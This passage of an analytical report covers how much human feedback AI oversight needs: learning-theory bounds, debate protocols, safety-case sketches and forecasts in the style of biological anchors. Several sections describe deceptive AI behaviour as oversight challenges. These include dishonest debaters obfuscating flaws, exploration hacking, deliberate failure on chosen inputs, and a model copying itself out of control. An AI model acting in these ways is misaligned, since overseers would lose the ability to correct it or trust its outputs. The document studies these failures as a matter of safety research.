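where ℓ is its average loss on the n training examples and λ measures its complexity. Suppose an unintended solution is simpler by 10 units of λ, while the intended one has a loss lower by 0.001. The theory favours the unintended solution until n reaches about 117,000, and after that more data favours the intended one. If the two solutions never differ on the training data, their losses are equal and additional examples only strengthen the case for the simpler one. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, so this is a possible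 mechanism and not a prediction about any particular model.

### Replies and what they leave unsolved

Collecting labels online is the most direct response to overoptimisation. In the one-in-a-million example, if the policy began to give the bad answer often, labellers would see it and could correct its score after a few comparisons. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·ln k to the gold reward. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round.

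If labellers prefer the confident wrong answer 60 percent of the time, new labels will repeat that bias in every round. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that online training gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors can still occur. If each round's loss is at most 1, a total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds permits complete failure in any 1,000 of them.

Better instructions can reduce the bias. Suppose that requiring labellers to check each claim against a source lowers the wrong answer's share of choices from 60 to 45 percent. By Hoeffding's inequality, 600 labels are then enough for the majority to pick the correct answer with 95 percent confidence. If the share falls only to 55 percent, the majority of 600 labels picks the wrong answer with the same confidence. Checking takes time, so a budget buys fewer labels, but a developer who suspects a bias of this size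 should usually accept that. Instructions won't help with work that labellers can't check. When people disagree, instructions can tell everyone which standard to apply, but someone still has to choose the standard.

A comment in the discussion of UK AISI's agenda suggests that developers assume people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions. They would then design the procedure, such as a debate between AI systems, to report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could change the result. This assumption is weaker than assuming unbiased labels, but it still requires a limit on how often people are wrong, and that limit can't be derived from the labels themselves.

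Abstention lets a model decline to answer when its uncertainty is high or the question looks dangerous. UK AISI points out that training then loses the model's responses to those difficult inputs. It lists as unsolved whether a system can abstain on unsafe questions and still keep total regret bounded. Abstention also does little about bias, because a reward model trained on a thousand labels favouring the wrong answer has low uncertainty about it. Nor does it address deliberate failure, because a model that chooses which inputs to fail on would have no reason to abstain on them.

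The remaining reply is to use the model only where no single error can do much harm. An average-case bound is then close to what the developer needs, because losses build up slowly and people have time to notice and retrain. But a bias that fools labellers during training may also fool them afterwards, so they may not notice the losses. Low-stakes use also excludes much of what developers want from advanced systems. UK AISI's examples are medicine, law, policy-making and automated AI research. In the last of these, one error could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control. For such settings, UK AISI asks whether developers could run something like online training on proposed actions before the system carries them out.

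## Human judgement assisted by AI and bounds on how often to ask

One response to work that people can't check is to ask them about a smaller piece of it. In scalable oversight, developers use AI systems to find a piece that a person can judge, and the person's answer settles the rest. This may take fewer judgements than ordinary preference labelling, but each one could take much longer. The feedback budget for a training run then has three factors:

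hours = tasks × questions per task × hours per question

A thousand hours of human time is enough for 60,000 comparisons at a minute each, or for one half-hour question on each of 2,000 tasks. The theorems on scalable oversight mostly bound the number of questions per task. They are of little use for estimating the time each question takes or the number of tasks, which still depends on how quickly a model learns.

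### How debate narrows a question

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program while another model reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. They then disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can look that up without reading the program.

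Debaters can narrow a dispute over a long argument to a single step by repeatedly halving the argument. In each round, one debater states what the argument has established by its midpoint, and the other picks the half that contains the alleged mistake. For an argument with a million steps, this takes 20 rounds.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also analyses a more direct version of debate. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater, which makes it harder for a debater to give inconsistent answers. If people always answer the same question the same way, each debate needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. The honest debater can always win with about as much computation as the task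 takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

The theorem assumes that people could have checked the whole argument, given enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Those judgements define the right answer, so if people are wrong about the disputed step, the result of the debate will reflect their mistake.

### When judges disagree

The count rises steeply when people's answers vary. The debater then states the probability that a person would say yes at each step, and the judge polls people to check the disputed one. The number of judgements in the published protocol is

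192 · (150K)² · ln 100

where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's answers. If every probability shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the final answer's probability shifts by at most K points. With K = 1, the formula gives about 20 million judgements of a single step.

Much of the 20 million comes from the precision required, since the protocol tests whether the stated probability is off by more than 1/600. Hoeffding's inequality gives 664,000 judgements for that precision at 95 percent confidence. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so 20 million isn't a firm requirement. A single debate is guaranteed to give the right result only 60 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent requires taking the majority result of about 65 independent debates, which could use up to 1.3 billion judgements.

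K can also be far above 1. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and passes only if a reader approves all of them. If each clause's chance of approval falls from 100 to 99.9 percent, the contract's chance of passing falls to 37 percent. K is then close to 1,000, and the formula gives 20 trillion judgements, so reading the contract would take far less work.

A developer can reduce K by defining the full check differently, such as by a majority vote of many readers on each clause. The debaters simulate those extra readers, so the votes take no human time. The number of questions humans must answer therefore depends partly on how the developer specifies the task.

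Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge must read to decide a debate. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The opponent names a faulty gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads three more bits for the gate's claimed output and two inputs. For a billion gates, the total is 33 bits.

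They also prove a lower bound of log₂ n on the number of bits the judge must read if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, because a judge who reads k bits can only reach about 2^k positions. For a million input bits, the judge must read at least 20. The two bounds are unusually close, but they don't measure human effort, because one bit might record something easy to judge, such as whether a pixel is black, or something hard, such as whether a step in a medical argument is sound.

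### Arguments with flaws nobody can find

Debate gets harder when the full argument is too long to write out. The debaters then break a claim into subclaims and argue about only one of them. This creates the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it.

A quick test can show that the product of two large primes isn't prime, but finding its factors may be infeasible. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. To refute this, the honest debater has to find a factor. Both debaters know that one of the claims about the ranges is false, but the judge never sees which. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this problem also arose unprompted in earlier experiments.

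Prover-estimator debate is designed so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim for several levels, and a person judges the last claim. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover can't reliably find a large error in those estimates, so obfuscating the argument gives it little advantage.

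An honest prover can win only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose a conclusion has five true subclaims and holds if any three of them do. Three must fail to overturn it. If those three are chosen at random, each subclaim fails 60 percent of the time, and ρ is 5/3. If the conclusion needs all five, one failure is enough, so each subclaim fails 20 percent of the time and ρ is 5.

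Each debate uses one human judgement, and training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With eight levels, this is about 60 debates for the three-out-of-five argument and 390,625 for the argument that needs all five. Even the estimate of 60 may be too low, because the theorem guarantees a difference in average reward of about 1/60, and if rewards vary by around 1 from debate to debate, detecting that difference takes several thousand debates.

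The guarantee also requires a very capable prover. For 95 percent accuracy on the three-out-of-five argument, the prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly on all but about one question in 10,000, and the argument must be stable equally often. Ignoring constants, the bound on the estimator's computation is then about 10¹⁵ times the length of the question, and each operation may call the prover. The protocol may need little human judgement, but the proof doesn't show that the amount of computation is practical.

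If an argument is unstable, the prover loses even when it is right. This keeps false arguments from winning but makes the protocol much less useful for subjects like mathematics, where a conclusion often depends on every step. For such subjects, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest computer-checked proofs. Their first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A version from July 2026 corrects the error.

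### Spot checks with one AI

Some tasks may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), one AI records every human answer its argument relies on, in a form it can't secretly change later. The AI proves that its conclusion follows from those answers, and people check a random sample of them. If the conclusion would still hold with any 1 percent of the answers wrong, the protocol checks 200 answers. An AI with more than 1 percent of its answers wrong passes with a probability of at most about 13 percent. Checking 300 answers lowers this to 5 percent, as in the 3/n rule for testing a finished model.

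The method fails when everything depends on each answer, as in the contract example, because a person would have to check every answer. The developer must also have a description of how to do the task, even if following it would take too long. Chen and colleagues say that handling tasks people don't know how to do is an open problem.

### What a safety case for debate still needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human labour. Its developers reset the data centre after each run.

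The main gap in training is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its performance would then stop improving, just as it would if it had learned to debate well. The safety case needs evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. Training must also reach a point where neither debater could do much better with a different policy. Such a point exists, but ordinary training may not find it.

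Training also has to continue after deployment, with debates about the system's individual actions. That still leaves a small fraction of errors, so the sketch covers only settings where a few errors can't cause a disaster.

The case needs a limit on human judges' systematic error, which extra judgements don't remove. Buhl and colleagues propose checking judges' answers against known ones in fields like mathematics, though judges who do well there may do worse on questions without known answers.

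There are too many debates for people to judge them all, so the sketch uses an AI model of a human judge. This brings back the original sample complexity problem, because developers would need enough human judgements to train that model and to test it on the questions that debaters steer towards. A bound of one judgement per debate doesn't count these human judgements.

### Experiments with human judges

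In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about stories that they couldn't read in full but the human debaters could. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing a single expert who argued for the correct answer only half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate.

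These are substantial gains, but the debaters had information that the judges lacked. As Buhl and colleagues point out, the gains have so far not carried over to experiments where judges have the same or nearly the same information. A superhuman system's advantage may lie mostly in its reasoning, so those less favourable experiments could be more relevant. Most experiments also used simple debates with few levels, so they don't test whether the number of human judgements stays constant as arguments get longer, which is the theorems' main prediction.

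### Learners that ask for help

While the protocol in debate determines what humans are asked, another approach lets the AI decide when to ask, which matters most when a mistake can't be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. A low average risk isn't enough, because an agent that is 99.9999 percent safe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps.

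Their general result is negative. If the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one.

The positive result assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. A class with finite VC dimension qualifies if inputs aren't concentrated too heavily on a few situations. Under this assumption, the agent's total added risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero over time.

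The agent must also be able to transfer advice between similar situations. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and π(x) is the mentor's action there, the assumption is

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side is the distance between two situations multiplied by a constant, L, so copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation must be almost as safe as asking again. The agent doesn't need to know L or which features define the distance, but suitable features must exist, and for software they may be hard to find. A command to delete a test database can differ by one word from a command to delete the real one. If the features place those situations close together, L must be very large, and the assumption rules out almost nothing.

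*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions permanently change what happens next. Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time, even without resets.

Questions to a mentor can grow "more slowly than time" at very different rates. Over a million steps, growth as the square root of time could mean 1,000 questions, while growth as time to the power 0.99 could mean 871,000. The result shows that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient, but a developer would need the exact rate and its constants to work out how many mentors to hire.

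### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they agree. Each has its own beliefs about which state a task is in, but they all use the same function to score the states. They agree when their expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. For one person, one AI and one task with D states, the number of messages is at most of the order of

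D + 1/(ε²δ²)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the second term is 160,000. If 50 yes-or-no features describe the task, D is about 10¹⁵. An earlier theorem by Scott Aaronson covers two parties who start with the same beliefs. It gives a bound of order 1/(δε²), which is 8,000 here, regardless of the number of states.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a person and an AI need 10¹⁵ messages. Nayebi's lower bound depends on the number of tasks and participants. When either is exponentially large, every protocol needs a correspondingly large amount of communication, even if everyone is rational and has unlimited computing power. Nayebi's protocol still works when participants have limited computing power and messages are noisy, but it becomes exponentially slower.

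The lower bound is a good reason not to seek agreement on every possible task separately. It's weaker evidence about a system that can generalise. Plaut and colleagues need fewer questions because they assume that one answer helps with many similar situations. A forecast of how much feedback is needed depends on how much of that structure real tasks have, which neither theorem measures.

### Which results depend on hard problems

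An information-theoretic bound holds however much computing power the participants have, while a computational guarantee may hold only if a cheating AI can't solve some hard problem. Most of the limits on how many questions to ask humans are information-theoretic, so faster algorithms wouldn't change them.

| Result | Human input | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | A fixed number of judgements per debate, or proportional to K² if answers vary | None |
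| Bits read in a debate | At least log₂ n, at most log₂ s + 3 | None |
| Prover-estimator debate | One judgement per debate, about ρ^d debates per training signal | None, but the estimator needs more computation than the prover |
| Spot checks with one AI | 200 if the task tolerates 1 percent wrong answers | Secure hash functions |
| One AI, answers given by a low-degree polynomial | One question | SIS, a lattice problem |
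| Asking a mentor | Grows more slowly than time | None |
| Nayebi's agreement, one person and one AI | At most of the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages in total | None |

Chen and colleagues also give spot-check protocols that need no hardness assumption. The protocols take more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers. Their one-question result requires a mathematical structure that can be built into a database, but there's no reason to expect that structure in human judgement.

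None of these results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Beame's *CSE 599I Course Notes* (2024) presented this kind of assumption, then still open, as a reasonable strengthening of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof.

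The one-question protocol relies only on there being no polynomial-time method for solving SIS, and the refutation doesn't provide one. The prime-number example depends on factoring being hard, but faster-than-exponential factoring algorithms were already known. A fast factoring method would undermine that example but not the theorem about prover-estimator debate. Better algorithms could help honest debaters find some hidden flaws, though an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still too slow to use.

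## Forecasting how much human oversight future systems need

A sample complexity bound that is too loose for setting next month's budget could still help with a forecast several years ahead, where even the order of magnitude is uncertain. Forecasters have used learning theory this way at least once, to estimate how much computation advanced AI would take.

### The data term in a forecast of computation

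Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The main formula is

training computation = F · H · K · P^α

P is the number of parameters in the model, and K · P^α is the number of data points it needs. H, the horizon length, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model. It differs from the effective horizon that Laidlaw and colleagues measured in games. F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of experience. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the hypotheses that use this formula carry 75 percent of the forecast's weight.

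One of Cotra's examples is a model with 3 billion parameters that learns new video games as fast as people do. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it needs about 65 billion data points. If each is an hour of play and the model performs 10¹¹ operations per second, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which Cotra priced at $200 million. (The printed formula has 10¹¹ in place of the number of parameters, but the result is right for 3 billion.)

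Part 2 of Cotra's report takes its starting guess for α from learning theory. Many theorems imply that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which would make α equal to 1. Cotra treated this as weak evidence and adjusted the guess using experiments. Experiments on language models gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on what the researchers measured, and a wider set of supervised learning tasks gave 1.39. Cotra settled on a median of 0.8, with a broad range around it. The constant K came from past training runs rather than from theorems.

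Forecasts for much larger models depend heavily on the exponent. A model 100,000 times larger than today's would need 71 times as much data if the exponent is 0.37, 10,000 times as much if it is 0.8, and about 9 million times as much if it is 1.39.

In 2022, DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that developers should increase data in proportion to parameters to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, nostalgebraist (2022) asked what this meant for Cotra's forecast. Jacob Hilton replied that α now looked like 1, so a model 100,000 times larger would take ten times as much computation to train as Cotra estimated. That would delay the forecast by a few years. But nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's range for α was broad and already gave substantial weight to values of 1 and above.

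The data term has held up fairly well. Its median exponent was probably a little low, and the theorems' value was closer. This is only modest support for the theorems, though, because DeepMind measured how best to divide computation between a larger model and more data, while the theorems are about how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. DeepMind's models were also thousands of times smaller than Cotra's median transformative model, which has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

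Cotra didn't use the data term to forecast human labels, and it would forecast them badly. For a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, it gives about 120 billion data points, while Stiennon and colleagues trained one that size on about 65,000 comparisons. Cotra expected training to need much less human feedback than the formula suggests. If predicting people's approval takes far fewer parameters than doing the work, a small amount of feedback can train a small reward model, which can score a much larger model's output as often as needed. Nika and colleagues' comparison of RLHF with direct preference optimization supports this argument.

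### The growth rate that was wrong

Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later assessment, puts the forecast at about 30 percent a year and the observed rate at about 200 percent. Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close, but effective computation, which combines all three factors, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

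An error in a growth rate compounds. After five years of progress at 30 percent a year, a given amount of computation accomplishes 3.7 times as much. At 200 percent a year, it accomplishes 243 times as much.

Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. But even the original rate would have been far too low. Later research found that the rate can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones.

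Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the component she had researched least. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model still gave less than a 10 percent chance to timelines as short as the current median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities like algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time.

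For human oversight, the corresponding quantity is growth in label efficiency, or how quickly better methods reduce the number of labels a task needs. Suppose a task takes a million labels today. If label efficiency improves by 30 percent a year, the same task will take about 269,000 labels in five years. If it improves by 200 percent a year, the task will take about 4,100. These rates are borrowed from computation, and nobody has measured a long-run rate for labels. Getting this rate wrong could cause a much larger forecasting error than using a slightly wrong exponent in a theorem.

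### From labels to person-years

A simple forecast of human oversight multiplies three quantities:

person-years = labels × hours per label × raters per label / 2,000

These estimates assume a working year of 2,000 hours. If one rater spends two minutes on each label, a million labels take about 17 person-years and a billion take about 16,700. These are the two label counts in Asghari and colleagues' thousandfold projection. If each label takes two hours of an expert's time, a million labels take 1,000 person-years, or 3,000 with three experts per label.

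Suppose, for illustration, that the number of labels could be anything from 100,000 to a billion, the time per label from one minute to 40 hours, and the number of raters per label from one to ten. If the three factors are independent and every order of magnitude within a range is equally likely, the number of labels accounts for 56 percent of the variance in the logarithm of total rater time, time per label for 40 percent, and the number of raters for 4 percent. Even if a theorem gave the exact number of labels, total rater time could still vary by a factor of 24,000.

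Sample complexity theorems constrain the number of labels but count every label as one unit, whether it takes a minute or a week. The debate theorems have the same limitation. Theory can be used to calculate how adding raters improves accuracy. If each expert is right 70 percent of the time and experts make independent mistakes, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent.

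Time per label resembles the horizon length in Cotra's formula, which was also hard to estimate. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious.

Horizon length mattered less than the reviewers might have expected because effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, a rate that makes up for a 60-fold increase in horizon length in less than two years. Human labour does not grow at a comparable rate. If judgements take two hours instead of two minutes, they require 60 times as many person-hours, and a laboratory that doubled its labelling workforce every year would take about six years to supply them. Time per label is therefore a more serious problem for forecasting oversight than horizon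 length was for forecasting computation.

A few slow judgements can also take up most of the total labelling time. If 99 percent of labels take two minutes each and 1 percent take 40 hours each, the average is 26 minutes, and the slow labels account for 92 percent of the time. A forecaster who knows only how long a typical label takes could therefore underestimate the total by a factor of 13.

Developers may be able to avoid many of the slow judgements. Cotra suggests rewarding immediate behaviour that people expect to have good long-term results, much as parents reward children for doing homework. Developers could also train a model on short reasoning steps and combine them into longer work. Both methods could keep labels quick to produce even as tasks grow longer. But the first requires people to know which behaviour leads to good results, and the second requires a task that divides into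 steps people can judge separately. Neither condition is likely to hold if an AI system's research plan depends on ideas its overseers don't understand.

### Where the number of labels could come from

A forecaster can estimate the number of labels from a bound, a fitted learning curve or past budgets. The table converts several earlier figures into person-years, assuming one rater per label.

| Source of the figure | Labels | Person-years at 2 minutes | Person-years at 2 hours |
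|---|---|---|---|
| Recent published projects | 100,000 | 1.7 | 100 |
| Fitted curve, information-directed method | 1 million | 17 | 1,000 |
| Test-set bound, failure rate below one in a million | 3 million | 50 | 3,000 |
| Linear upper bound, typical inputs | 37 million | 617 | 37,000 |
| Fitted curve, offline method | 1 billion | 16,700 | 1 million |

The two fitted curves in the table describe the same projected win rate, but the linear bound concerns an error in the learned reward, and the test-set bound concerns a model that has finished training. The rows therefore aren't all estimates of one quantity, and a forecaster has to choose what to predict before choosing a method.

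#### What lower bounds can rule out

Lower bounds apply to every method, including those nobody has invented yet, and this advantage matters more the further ahead someone is forecasting. A forecast based on a current algorithm may be outdated in a year, as happened with algorithmic progress in Cotra's model, but a lower bound holds as long as its assumptions do.

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so n comparisons can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. A developer who has to identify one of a million candidate rules therefore needs at least 20 comparisons, whatever the algorithm. If people had to supply a million bits of information that a model couldn't get anywhere else, a plan to align it with 10,000 comparisons would fail.

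Nobody knows how many bits of information a pretrained model lacks, and the number could be small. People can also provide more than one bit at a time by writing an instruction or correcting an answer. The counting bound therefore can't rule out that little human feedback will be enough unless someone first shows how much information is missing.

The test-set bound needs much weaker assumptions. If a regulator wants evidence from random testing that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs 3 million tests without a failure. Better training doesn't change that number. At two expert hours per test, a forecast of 100 person-years for the whole process is too low. The developer could reduce the human work by having an AI system mark the tests, but the guarantee would then depend on the marker's accuracy.

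Most lower bounds for preference learning are less useful in forecasts because their constants are unstated and they don't account for other sources of information a developer may have, such as the AI judge that Xu and colleagues use or the old labels that Bose and colleagues reuse.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method but still finds it useful for limiting the range of plausible dates. These limits are looser than a theorem's bounds because they rest on judgement, so a surprise can break them. Today's learning curve gives a similarly loose upper limit on the number of labels needed for oversight. A developer who wants the same performance on the same task in five years can still use today's method, so they shouldn't need more labels. This limit doesn't apply to a new task or a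 stricter target.

#### Whether measured curves make theory unnecessary

A learning curve from a pilot study reflects what the model learned in pretraining, how inconsistent the labellers are and how well the training method works, whereas a theorem has to make assumptions about all three. Someone who can measure the curve might reasonably see no need for the theorem, especially since the linear bound was more than a hundred times too high even on simple robotics tasks.

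Forecasters of computation have moved in this direction. Epoch AI criticises Cotra's model because its many free variables produce a very broad range of training requirements. Epoch AI's own method, the Direct Approach, uses measured scaling laws to bound the computation needed for transformative AI.

Measurements can also be misleading. The language-model experiments that Cotra relied on had a problem with the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. As nostalgebraist explains, this made models trained for only a few steps look worse than they should have. Those included the models with the least data, so the fitted curve probably overstated how quickly more data helps. The simple estimate of α = 1 from the theorems would have been a useful warning that the measured exponent might be wrong.

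Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. In an invented example, a model loses 40 percent of comparisons against a fixed rival after 20,000 labels and 30 percent after 200,000. A power law fitted to these two points predicts that reducing losses to 20 percent will take 5.1 million labels. If the second measurement had been 31 percent, the forecast would be 10.5 million, and if it had been 29 percent, 2.9 million. An error of one percentage point therefore changes the forecast by a factor of about two. If losses level off at 25 percent because the labellers share a bias, no number of labels will be enough, and two measurements are too few to detect the plateau.

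Measured curves for human feedback are also scarce. Asghari and colleagues describe their 2026 study as the first systematic one of how performance scales with the amount of human data, but its labels came from a simulator. Their published projection to a million labels predicts how two training methods will compare, not how many labels a future system will require. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, participants in a large forecasting tournament predicted some inputs to Cotra's model, including hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency, but not training requirements, which include the data term.

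Theory can make fitted learning curves more reliable without replacing them. It suggests which shapes to fit, including one in which error levels off at a floor that more labels can't lower. Theorists have also begun to predict the exponent of language models' learning curves from measured statistics of text, without fitting any parameters. A similar result for preferences would let forecasters check a measured exponent against a predicted one, but they would still have to measure the level of the curve.

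#### Past budgets as a baseline

Forecasting from past budgets requires no assumptions about reward functions or the shape of a curve. Those budgets already reflect discarded labels and limits on how fast developers could hire. They also show what developers thought was worth paying for, which helps in forecasting spending. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons in 2020, and Skywork-Reward-V2 used roughly 100,000 in 2025. This amounts to growth of about 9 percent a year, although the two projects were quite different. If the trend continued for another five years, the total would reach about 154,000 labels, far below any estimate based on parameter counts.

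This baseline is probably the best of the three for a project that closely resembles earlier ones, since a forecaster can adjust it for known differences in price or labelling time. But the counts come from published research, and the leading laboratories disclose little about their own. The counts also measure how much feedback developers bought, which may be less than safety required. If every laboratory spent too little on checking rare failures, a forecast based on past budgets would also be too low.

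Past budgets are least informative about oversight of new kinds of work. Nearly all the recorded labels are quick judgements of short clips or pieces of text, so they provide little evidence about how many two-hour expert reviews an AI research system would need. A pilot study of 1,000 such reviews would be a better guide. It would take one person-year and provide the start of a learning curve and a measured distribution of review times. The distribution may be more valuable, because it can't be derived from a theorem.

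## What would make a bound useful to a laboratory's decisions

A useful bound separates the values that would lead a laboratory to different choices, so how precise it has to be depends on the choice. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 labels and can afford 100,000 more. If its target takes between 1 million and 10 billion labels, the laboratory knows the target is out of reach. If the target takes between 150,000 and 300,000, the range is far narrower, but the laboratory still doesn't know whether to buy more labels. Even the uncertainty in a range of 10,000 to 10 billion doesn't affect the decision if the laboratory would do the same thing at both ends.

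### Whether to buy more labels

For this decision, a laboratory needs to know how much the next batch will improve the model. Suppose the remaining loss after n labels is proportional to n^(−b). Doubling the labels then removes a share of it equal to

1 − 2^(−b)

which is 6.7 percent at b = 0.1 and 12.9 percent at b = 0.2. No other constant matters.

A stopping rule compares the value of this share with the price of more labels. In an invented example, doubling a set of 100,000 labels costs $100,000, and the laboratory would pay $1 million to eliminate the remaining loss and proportionally less to reduce it. Doubling is worth $67,000 at b = 0.1, so the laboratory should stop, and $129,000 at b = 0.2, so it should buy. It breaks even at b = 0.152.

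The usual 1/√n theorems suggest an exponent of 0.5, at which doubling the number of labels removes 29 percent of the loss. But that exponent describes how fast a guarantee improves, and a particular model's loss can fall more slowly. The laboratory can measure its own exponent by training once on 10,000 of its labels and once on all 100,000. If the model trained on all the labels loses 30 percent of comparisons against a fixed rival, the model trained on 10,000 should lose about 38 percent if the exponent b is 0.1 and 48 percent if it is 0.2.

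By the usual normal approximation, about 1,100 test comparisons for each model are enough to distinguish an exponent of 0.1 from the break-even value. An exponent closer to break-even takes more comparisons to distinguish, but a wrong choice also costs less. An exponent of 0.14 takes about 19,000 comparisons for each model. At a dollar a comparison, testing both models would cost $38,000 to avoid a $7,500 mistake.

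The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Asghari and colleagues fitted a power law to their losses, though their text doesn't give the exponents. Aouad and colleagues fitted the square root of ln n to the improvement in reward and didn't compare it with a power law that levels off. Over their range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, such a power law with b = 0.1 follows almost the same curve (R² above 0.99), so it would be hard to tell the two apart from their data.

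Whether the power law or the square-root formula is right makes little difference to the next purchase. Doubling from 300,000 comparisons would add 8 percent to the improvement made over that range under the power law and 9 percent under the square-root formula. A thousandfold increase would add 58 percent under the power law and 85 percent under the square-root formula, so the choice of formula matters more for long-range forecasts.

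### Which outputs to have labelled

A laboratory choosing between two ways of collecting labels needs only the ratio of the label counts. Suppose offline labels would cost $100,000, and online collection would add $50,000 in engineering costs. Online collection pays for itself if it cuts the number of labels by more than half. A threefold saving would be enough, as would the tenfold saving in Asghari and colleagues' simulation. A laboratory could estimate the ratio from two theoretical bounds without knowing their constants, but only if both bounds were loose by about the same factor.

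Choosing which pairs to label within one method takes even less information. If a score ranks the candidate pairs correctly, the laboratory can label the best ones first without knowing how many labels the whole project will take.

### How to divide work between people and AI raters

Of the four decisions, testing has the best bound. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, 2024) considered a developer who wants to know how often a model's outputs are good. An AI judge scores many outputs as good or bad, and people score a small random sample of them. The developer takes the judge's average score and corrects it by the average difference between the human and AI scores in the sample.

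This correction removes the judge's bias, and the best version of it reduces the number of human scores needed by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI scores. The limit is about 1.3 at ρ = 0.5, 2 at ρ = 0.7 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same kind of random samples. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging. A test that would need 1,000 human scores without the judge then needs at least 500 with it.

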